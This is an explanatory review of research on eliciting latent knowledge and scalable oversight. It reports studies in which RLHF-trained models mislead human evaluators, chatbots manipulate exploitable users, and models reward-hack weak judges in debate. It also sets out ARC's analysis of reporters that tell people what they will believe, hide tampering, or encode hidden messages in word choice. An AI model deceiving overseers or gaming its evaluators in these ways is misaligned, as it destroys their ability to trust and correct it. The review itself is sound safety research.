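Then 35 experienced readers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, with ten minutes per program, judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The researchers had the correct answers and paid more for correct judgments. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgments a good deal:

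| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The labellers who judged programs spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests for the later model, so they hadn't become lazier. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a labeller wrote. The earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and stopped contradicting itself. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model misled people far less often.

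A later check of the code changed what the reading results mean. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the training program had cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

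They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, while the original decline may have been related to the older model or the way it answered.

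Wen and colleagues replied that labellers in real life also lack time and information, and that the limits on the reward model were part of the design. Many labellers do work under such conditions, but the paper had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and had not mentioned these limits. The critique does not refute all of the original results. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people or rerun the programming task, where the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also don't dispute that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people.

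Because the stories were cut, the model could not have known the right answer in most of the reading examples, so it had no latent knowledge to conceal. It learned to make guesses sound convincing, which is a different problem from knowing about a theft and reporting that the diamond is safe. The corrected rerun didn't test concealment either, because it let the reward model see the story too. A closer test would give the full story to the model and withhold it from the reward model, but neither team ran that version.

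Carroll's talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* describes a simulation in which a chatbot learned from its users' feedback, and some users rewarded harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users could be exploited this way, the model learned to recognise them from their character traits and manipulate them, while treating the rest much as before. Every simple countermeasure the researchers tried failed, and many made things worse. Because the users were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens to real people. But it illustrates why a small share of bad labels can be enough to teach a model harmful behaviour, since a model that can tell where the errors are can exploit them without losing reward on the other labels.

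### Strong models with weak teachers

Researchers can also replace the human labeller with a weaker model, which makes experiments cheaper and lets them control how large the gap is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They then calculated the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

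PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the same student trained on correct answers scores 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

Nearly all the students did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, was enough for GPT-4 to recover about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% when the teacher was closer to the student in size. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10%.

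The students also copied their teachers' mistakes, because they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and its student agrees with it 75% of the time, at least 15% of the student's answers must be copied errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

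Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differ from the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's errors. The term helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. It also relies on the student initially favouring the true answer. If the student instead tended to predict what people would say, the term would make it more confident in those predictions.

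The most surprising result is that larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky. The researchers caution that human errors may be much easier for a model to copy than a small language model's errors, because the human writing it was trained on contains many more of them. They call this problem imitation saliency. The students' original training also included many correct answers written by people, so the experiment shares the weakness of Christiano's translation test.

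Later work has mostly tried to explain why students improve on their teachers at all. One line of theory connects the improvement to misfit, the discrepancy between the student's answers and the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises these results as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where ε is a remainder that the theory has to keep small. A human simulator has no misfit, so the formula promises it no improvement. Misfit can have several causes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the student is unable to fit the teacher's mistakes, and notes that many such analyses don't show that ordinary training would produce the improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including constraints on the student and stopping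 before it has absorbed the errors. The paper also studies a student that has no more capacity than its teacher and trains to the end, where the number of examples the teacher has labelled becomes important.

These explanations affect how to choose labellers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher must be accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a teacher. A student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so a teacher that makes more mistakes can be the better choice if the student can't learn those mistakes. For some simple students, deciding how much to trust each teacher from the teachers' errors alone can be arbitrarily worse than taking the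 student into account.

This result supports the worry about imitation saliency when the labellers are human. A model that has learned in detail how people see and reason can represent the exact errors that a well-placed photograph would cause them to make. Larger students filtered out the mistakes of small language models, but that gives little reassurance about mistakes the student already understands.

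By 2026, several methods no longer trained the strong model to imitate a weak model's answers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation pulls the strong model down towards the weak one's level. It instead trains the strong model in the direction of the difference between a better weak model and a worse one. *Allspark* (2026) describes a related approach, which rewards the strong model for outputs that reinforcement learning made more likely in a weak model. Subtracting one weak model from another removes the faults they share. But if people were fooled while training the better model, whatever fooled them is part of the difference, and the strong model learns it along with the skill.

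## Would better-informed labellers solve the problem?

The human simulator passes the baseline training because every label records what someone concluded from the video and the plan. If the labeller knew more than the video and the plan show, the human simulator would get some labels wrong, and the direct translator would have an advantage. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to produce such labels. Each rules out the bad reporter that defeated the previous method but allows a better-informed one.

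### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

A trusted person could operate the SmartVault, try to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then supply the label. The operator starts from the effect they want and looks for a way to achieve it, so they know things that an equally clever viewer would have to guess. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and plans to use flaw 9. The viewer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the picture is genuine. A viewer who checks three flaws at random has a 3% chance of including the right one, so a reporter that copies the viewer will get nearly all of these cases wrong.

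A more thorough reporter can still pass training. It reasons only with human concepts but makes the best inference it can with them, like a viewer who checks all hundred flaws. If the predictor correctly forecasts a clean picture, it must have inferred that the plan uses flaw 9, and the thorough reporter can infer that too. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator also gets the label wrong. The training set therefore contains no case that favours the direct translator.

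The two reporters differ once the SmartVault finds a plan that no operator could have designed. For example, it might use harmless-looking commands to corrupt a computer's memory through a physical property of transistors that people don't know about. The thorough reporter checks every human explanation, finds no tampering, and reports that the diamond is safe. Operators could not have supplied a label that trained it to answer differently, because anyone who entered those commands would have done so by luck and been as surprised by the result as the viewer.

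### Assistants that extend human understanding

AI assistants might help people learn the concepts they lack. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Each system is supposed to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. In iterated amplification, people and AI assistants split a hard question into easier ones until each piece is small enough for a person to check. The combined answers then serve as the label for the original question.

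Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such techniques work and produce assistants that do science and honestly describe what they find. An operator who has learned about the transistor fault from these assistants can plan thefts that exploit it and label them correctly. A reporter limited to today's human concepts then fails in training.

The remaining difficulty is that acquiring knowledge through science could take more resources than training the predictor. The predictor learns through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's settings to lower the loss, and these adjustments don't have to make sense to anyone. Science, even when AI speeds it up, proceeds by steps that people can follow. Either process could take fewer resources, depending on the piece of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the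 shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could plausibly take far more resources to train.

ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the predictor. Within that budget, the predictor may learn things that the assistants cannot yet explain. The bad reporter now reasons with the best understanding people could reach on the same budget. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it misses tampering that relies on things people still don't understand. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could defeat this counterexample by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, at a similar cost.

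### Adopting the model that predicts best

Imitative generalisation tries to close this gap by using gradient descent to improve the human picture of the world. It searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net. For each change, a trained model estimates what people, helped by AI, would forecast if they adopted it. The search favours changes that lead to accurate forecasts and penalises those that people find improbable. A natural score for a change z is

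log P(videos | people adopt z) + log P(z),

where P(z) is the probability that people give to the change being right. An operator then adopts the winning change, runs the vault and labels the results. Christiano and colleagues consider this more speculative than debate or amplification, but they again assume that it works as intended.

The plan relies on the improved net still having nodes for things like diamonds and robbers. Ideally, people would gain a better account of transistors and keep their understanding of everyday objects. But the search selects for accurate forecasts, and the net that forecasts best may have no nodes for those objects. Or it could keep a node called "diamond" whose meaning has changed, which would be worse than having no node if nobody noticed. People could then forecast the footage extremely well without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room.

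### A model with no word for "diamond"

A predictor that tracks atoms might have no node for diamonds in its net, which would be an extreme case of ontology mismatch. The reporter would need a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and would have to apply it to an enormous number of atoms. The direct translator described earlier, which searched every point in space for the diamond, was doing a fairly simple translation by comparison.

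Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Their predictor uses these rules to assign probabilities to possible histories of every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the counts in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally.

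To say whether there is a D at a certain place and time, the direct translator needs to know which pattern of live cells a D is. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator uses only the counts to work out which objects a person would infer. Both can give the same answers as long as the counts don't mislead anyone. The match between an object and its pattern is easy to state for the five-cell D, but it could be very complicated for larger objects.

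Christiano and colleagues don't expect real mismatches to be this simple. A model might make long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about models whose internal workings contain nothing that people would recognise as a concept, though they think language models might mostly use human concepts.

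Better labels can leave people with a model that predicts very well but no way to tell which parts of it stand for the things they care about. Even people who had the whole model could not then use it to judge whether a proposed plan was dangerous. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the task of finding this correspondence "ontology identification" and describes it as a crucial sub-problem of ELK. Christiano came to the problem because he worried that training might produce an agent with its own aims. He looked for ways to learn what such an agent would know without building it, and found that people might be unable to use that knowledge.

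Recognising the right match between a model and human concepts may be much easier than discovering the model. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving humanity the program that simulates our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but perhaps only a few years to find themselves in the running program, because the right match would "click into place". The researchers want to describe how people would recognise that match for any model, so that developers could use the description to train a reporter.

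"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. A real predictor may also contain learned optimisation, meaning it runs its own searches or trains smaller models while making a forecast. Those inner models could hold latent knowledge too, which a reporter would have to elicit. The authors have some ideas for handling this, but they don't think they can judge them until they have solved the simpler case.

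### Staying ahead of the models in use

These counterexamples cover any predictor that could exist, but a developer has to supervise only the ones it uses. Christiano and colleagues describe a common reason for optimism, which is that developers could train only systems weak enough for people to supervise with assistance, and then use those systems to help find a way to align stronger ones.

Scalable oversight means methods for judging an AI's actions that still work when the AI is very capable. In his post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) expects much of the risk to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people. He argues that developers would probably see what was wrong with a dangerous action if they spent a whole project's budget on checking it, but these models will take a great many actions and the budget for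 each will be small. In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI submits a change to a company's code. A reviewer who studied the AI's full record and tests could eventually tell whether it had added a security flaw, but doing this for every change would be too expensive. In such cases, assistants only need to make checking cheaper and don't have to explain things that no person could understand.

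This is a good reason to use assisted labellers even though they fail in the worst case, but the argument depends on the gap in ability between people and models staying small. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and estimates how often the weaker one succeeds in four such games. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked best for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

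*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a different objection to having AI systems do alignment research. Much of this research is hard to check, so it may contain more undetected systematic errors than research done by people. Debate and similar methods also have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten arguments that share one mistaken assumption should not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

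Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, pointed out in a forum comment that debate and amplification are shortcuts through a much larger calculation, in which people would examine every branch of an argument. If people are consistently biased, even the full calculation may give the wrong answer. Some debate rules may still tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for them.

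Christiano and colleagues would use debate and amplification as far as possible if they had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice. They would combine these methods with deliberately tricky cases and train some reporters on data kept from the predictor, so that the predictor could not reliably infer what the labellers could detect.

### Experiments with assisted judges

Some apparent gains from a model's assistance come from people trusting its answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people did worse the longer they talked to the model, and best when they didn't talk to it. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew themselves and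 accepted the model's answers on the rest. That strategy raises the average score when the model is usually right, but people who use it won't catch the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers each considered 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each one, they read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and researched it online. Half also received research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. These research questions gave no overall advantage, and people in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers tested only simple forms of help and caution that the result is only weak evidence about more elaborate ones.

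In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested full debates on obscure topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, for three turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one statement, either the true or the false one, and answered the judge's questions.

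| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant for people and for GPT-5.2, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Individual people who had read a debate still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but these judges would still make poor labellers. The benefit reportedly carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a change of that size could easily be chance.

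Persuasive tricks also work in debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to an early piece of information. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation may have less effect.

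Training gives a model many chances to find such weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether it was correct. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also acted as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, and it stayed near its peak. This stability matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

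But the critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to cap criticisms at 150 words, and they think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

These results support using debate to catch mistakes that a judge can recognise once someone points them out, such as a mathematical error on the page. The SmartVault poses a harder problem. An opponent could say that there is a photograph over the lens, but the camera would show only the diamond, so the judge would need some other way to check.

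### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, tries to use flawed feedback without first correcting it. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, so the model can learn how its reward depends on who is judging. The model is then given a description of an ideal evaluator. The researchers present the method as a way to draw on latent knowledge, and they tested it on two small open models.

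In the first experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political texts written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the viewpoint. They then gave the model 1,350 new pairs of opposing prompts, telling it the evaluator was unbiased. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model had treated both sides equally well.

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user had correctly added two one-digit numbers. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt expressed it as a "suggestibility level" from 33% to 100%. For the test, the researchers set this level to 0%, which the model had never seen. In both experiments, they also trained models without descriptions and with descriptions shuffled at random:

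| Training | Even-handed political answers | Wrongly told the user they were correct | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions helped in both experiments, but they didn't undo all the damage in the first. The original model had been more even-handed there, though it also refused more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training texts, so the grader, a closely related model, may have favoured their style. The method worked well in six of the nine arithmetic runs, but in the other three the model kept agreeing with users.

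The reward in the arithmetic experiment also made the task easier than it looks. Agreeing with a wrong answer receives a higher reward than correcting it only when s is above 1, meaning a suggestibility level above 67%. In about half of the training cases, the truth already received the higher reward, and the model could identify these cases from the description. Without the description, honesty and agreement received the same reward on average. The model had to extend a pattern of honest answers to even stricter evaluators, and the researchers could create that pattern because they knew the sums.

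Labels from people who were all fooled by the same photograph contain no such pattern. The political texts were wrong in opposite directions, so a balanced answer lay somewhere between them, but every label on a hidden theft would be "safe". Developers could still include cases where better-equipped evaluators caught tampering that others had missed. They could then hope that the model would extend the trend and catch tampering that even the best evaluators miss, but neither experiment tested this.

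One objection the researchers discuss is that developers may describe their evaluators inaccurately, but they think it is easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give perfect feedback. This seems reasonable for the SmartVault, since developers can truthfully say that the labellers saw only the camera footage, even if they don't know which labels are wrong. The researchers are less sure about a second objection, that a model may not take the description of an ideal evaluator at face value. If it has learned that such descriptions always refer to real people with ordinary cameras, it may answer as those people would and report that the diamond is safe.

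## Can training be made to prefer the truth over what people will believe?

Two reporters can give the same answers but compute them in different ways, and developers can try to make training favour one of them. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the 2022 competition, said that better data would probably not be enough. ARC expected to need a term in the loss that depends on a reporter's internal computation as well as its answers.

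If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss before a penalty is added, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties. Each puts the human simulator at a disadvantage in some situations, but for each one, they found a possible predictor with which training would favour the wrong reporter.

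### Favouring the simpler reporter

A direct translator seems simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to specify what each human concept corresponds to in the predictor's net, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, including how their concepts depend on one another. Developers already have ways to favour simple solutions, such as weight decay, which penalises large values in a network's settings. They could increase the translator's advantage by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need to specify only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need its whole model of people.

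A penalty on complexity favours the simulator over the translator once the predictor is large enough, because the simulator's model of people stays the same size while the translation can grow with the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that modelling human reasoning takes a million parameters and translation takes one parameter for every hundred nodes in the predictor's net. The translator is then simpler only until the net reaches 100 million nodes.

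Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents only physical fields. The translator would have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and then people. They admit that this example isn't realistic and that the physical world has a limited number of such layers. But their Game of Life example has a similar structure. The translator has to specify every cell in an object's pattern, so doubling the cells doubles what it must specify, while the rules people use for how objects behave grow more slowly.

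### Favouring the faster reporter

A penalty on computing time could favour the direct translator, which may only have to look up a few values to answer a question. The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, even to answer one question. But the translator's work, like its complexity, can grow with the predictor. If the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes, the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question.

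But the simulator's work can grow too. Inferring what lies behind a video can be extremely hard. The predictor has already made that inference in its own terms, so the translator can reuse it, while the simulator has to make the inference again using human concepts.

This helps only if developers can find training questions that the predictor has already answered but that take a long time to answer with human concepts. A question about an encrypted message wouldn't work. Neither the simulator nor the predictor could decrypt it, so the translator would have no advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might design a dataset of suitable questions, and they found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

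### The robber who fixes the camera first

A predictor that works through events in order computes the final video last. The human simulator needs that video, while the direct translator needs only the facts about the diamond, which the predictor works out earlier. The third penalty therefore increases with the total computation needed to produce the activations a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the reporter's own computation didn't count, it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

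Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the screen rips at minute 60. If computing each minute takes one unit of computation, the direct translator can report the theft after 10 units. The human simulator needs 60, because it has to compute events up to the rip to predict that a person will see the ripped screen.

Suppose a more careful robber first alters the camera at minute 5 so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. The robber will take the diamond at minute 10, but only if nobody can detect the theft. At minute 5, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that nobody will believe in one. A reporter whose answer depends only on what people will believe can therefore answer "safe" after 5 units, while the direct translator has to wait for 10.

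Such a reporter could answer "safe" if it found either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. Training would favour this rule if it saved time in some training cases without causing errors. For example, a robber might alter the camera and then abandon the theft. The diamond is still there, so the label "safe" is correct, and the reporter reaches that answer sooner by checking only what people will believe. If a later robber alters the camera and takes the diamond, the same rule wrongly gives the answer "safe".

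### Favouring reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator depends on the details of the predictor's net. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether node 38 and node 187 have the same value. If someone rearranged the net, the translator's answers would be nonsense. A human simulator needs only the nodes for the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The fourth penalty therefore rises with the number of predictors a reporter would work with.

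Nobody could count all those predictors, so Christiano and colleagues propose searching for the simplest predictor with which the reporter's answers would still look plausible to people. In simplified form, the penalty is

size of reporter + (size of real predictor − size of simplest predictor that fits).

The idea is that a translation also contains information about the predictor, so someone who has the translation needs less additional information to describe the predictor.

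A human simulator could get around this by memorising the real predictor. Before answering, it would check a few nodes at random and give nonsense answers if they didn't match the memorised predictor. It would then fit only the real predictor, so the part of the penalty in brackets would be zero. The table uses invented sizes and assumes that the real predictor has size 100, the simplest predictor that fits the translator has size 90, and the simplest one that fits the ordinary simulator has size 40.

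| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor has size 100 | Penalty if the predictor has size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, size 30 | 30 + 10 = 40 | at least 30 |
| Human simulator, size 20 | 20 + 60 = 80 | at most 25 |
| Human simulator that memorises the predictor | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 + 5 = 25 |

The penalty works only when the predictor takes a lot of space to describe. A predictor based on a few physical laws could have a short description and still apply those laws to an enormous number of atoms, which would make translation complex.

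A real predictor also has to describe the initial state, including the people in the room and their psychology, so its description might never be that short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the method, because a human simulator also contains a good description of people, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

### Favouring consistent answers

The fifth penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. A human simulator gives the most believable account of each video separately, but together those accounts may form an odd pattern.

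Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Across all plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans repeatedly access the same location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and then the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% for these plans. People notice the repeated access but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%.

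For these plans, the predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen about half the time. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. It treats these as independent events, so both happen in about 0.5% of cases.

The human simulator starts from the forecast picture and explains it as a person would. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in another 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one alone would explain the picture. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. A penalty on such unexplained negative correlations would favour the direct translator.

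A bad reporter could learn to remove the correlations. It would start with the human simulator's answers, work out which patterns the developers would find suspicious, and change some answers to cancel those patterns without contradicting the video. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. If the reporter could get that information only by running the predictor many times, cheating might take longer than translating.

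Arguing as the breaker, Christiano and colleagues suppose that a model of intermediate size reveals the same errors. If this model is twice as large as the human one and the predictor is a trillion times as large, the reporter can use the intermediate model many times and still save work. They call this argument far from watertight, and they think some consistency check may give the direct translator a large speed advantage.

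### The odds in 2021

None of the five penalties works for every possible predictor, but Christiano and colleagues found the attempts encouraging. They first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favours the direct translator. After finding several that do so in simple cases, they were no longer sure whether the problem was one fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones.

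*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also describes a less ambitious goal, in which a fast and consistent reporter might translate the predictor's state as one step but combine the result with dishonest shortcuts. People could then try to learn the same strategy in a form they understood, keep the translation and drop the shortcuts. The paper estimates a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work.

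Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how he and his co-authors saw the problem. His co-authors had different views. In their report, they were optimistic that there would be significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem is hard.

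That hope seems to have been too optimistic. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues wrote that the field had so far lacked a precise formal framework for the problem, and they offered no solution. ARC had meanwhile turned to flagging answers that a model produces for unusual reasons.

### What a prize-winning proposal had to survive

The competition asked for a training method that handled all the known counterexamples at once. Entrants had to assume that the predictor's net could be vastly larger than the human one and take a great deal of computation to translate, yet have a shorter description. They also had to assume that a person's mistaken belief might be predictable before the truth was, that tampering might never leave a clue, and that the plans that caused it might have nothing in common with plans whose tampering people could detect. Entrants could also win by showing that some of these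 conditions could not occur together.

ARC offered up to $50,000 for a promising new idea, or for one that took a new idea to defeat, but no entry won more than $20,000. It awarded 32 prizes, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A prize meant that, in ARC's judgement, the known counterexamples did not defeat the proposal, so the breaker had to assume something new about the world. ARC called many of these judgements fuzzy, and a prize did not mean that the proposal solved ELK.

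### Proposals that fail without a new assumption

If two situations look the same on camera, the human simulator gives the same answers for both, but the direct translator may give different ones. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers then vary with the state but need not match what happened to the diamond.

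Other entrants wanted to penalise a reporter if another model could use its internals to predict human behaviour. But a human simulator could store its model of people in scrambled form. Many researchers think it plausible that a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it. ARC thinks even simpler scrambling would defeat these proposals.

A larger group proposed training a reporter to be useful to a second AI, for example one that uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations. The direct translator's answers contain real information about those activations, so they should help. But a reporter can also encode information in its choice of words. If "the diamond is safe" and "yes, it's safe" stand for 0 and 1, twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages. The second AI can learn this code, while a person sees only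 ordinary answers. ARC thought such codes would almost always be available, so it gave these proposals only honourable mentions.

### Proposals that fail only if the world is worse

Better versions of this proposal restricted the reporter's wording or used questions with only a few possible answers, and they required the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter then has to hide its code in its choice of a complete and consistent story. ARC first imagined a code made of claims about the dark side of the moon, which nobody could check against the camera. Developers can exclude irrelevant questions, but if tampering is possible, the video also cannot settle many relevant facts, including whether any tampering took place. These versions won prizes because ARC thought it was a substantial further assumption that a practical code of this kind exists.

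Another prize-winning idea was to require that small changes in the world produce only small changes in the answers. For example, a robber might attempt ten thefts, raising a fake screen in one second, then half a second, and so on, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way because they are nearly identical. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine cases and a safe diamond in the tenth.

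Applying this requires a way to tell when two situations differ only slightly. The obvious method is to compare the predictor's activations, but a small difference in activations can correspond to a large difference in the world. If a predictor describes the world in sentences, adding "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning. Even in simple physics, a small change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it ends up. Neither ARC nor the entrants found a definition of smoothness that avoids such cases and still favours the direct translator.

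Several entrants proposed limiting which activations the reporter could read, which resembles the penalty on late results. If the reporter chooses what to read, the method fails again when the robber tampers with the camera first, because a few activations may determine what people will believe before the truth is available. Giving the reporter a fixed set for each question fails if the predictor stores facts in unpredictable places, such as in a list whose order depends on what it noticed first. A random set doesn't help if simulating what people will believe takes far fewer activations than translating what the predictor knows, since almost any set large enough for translation will also allow simulation. ARC was unsure whether some of these counterexamples were new enough to justify a prize, but most of the proposals combined several ideas and took more work to defeat.

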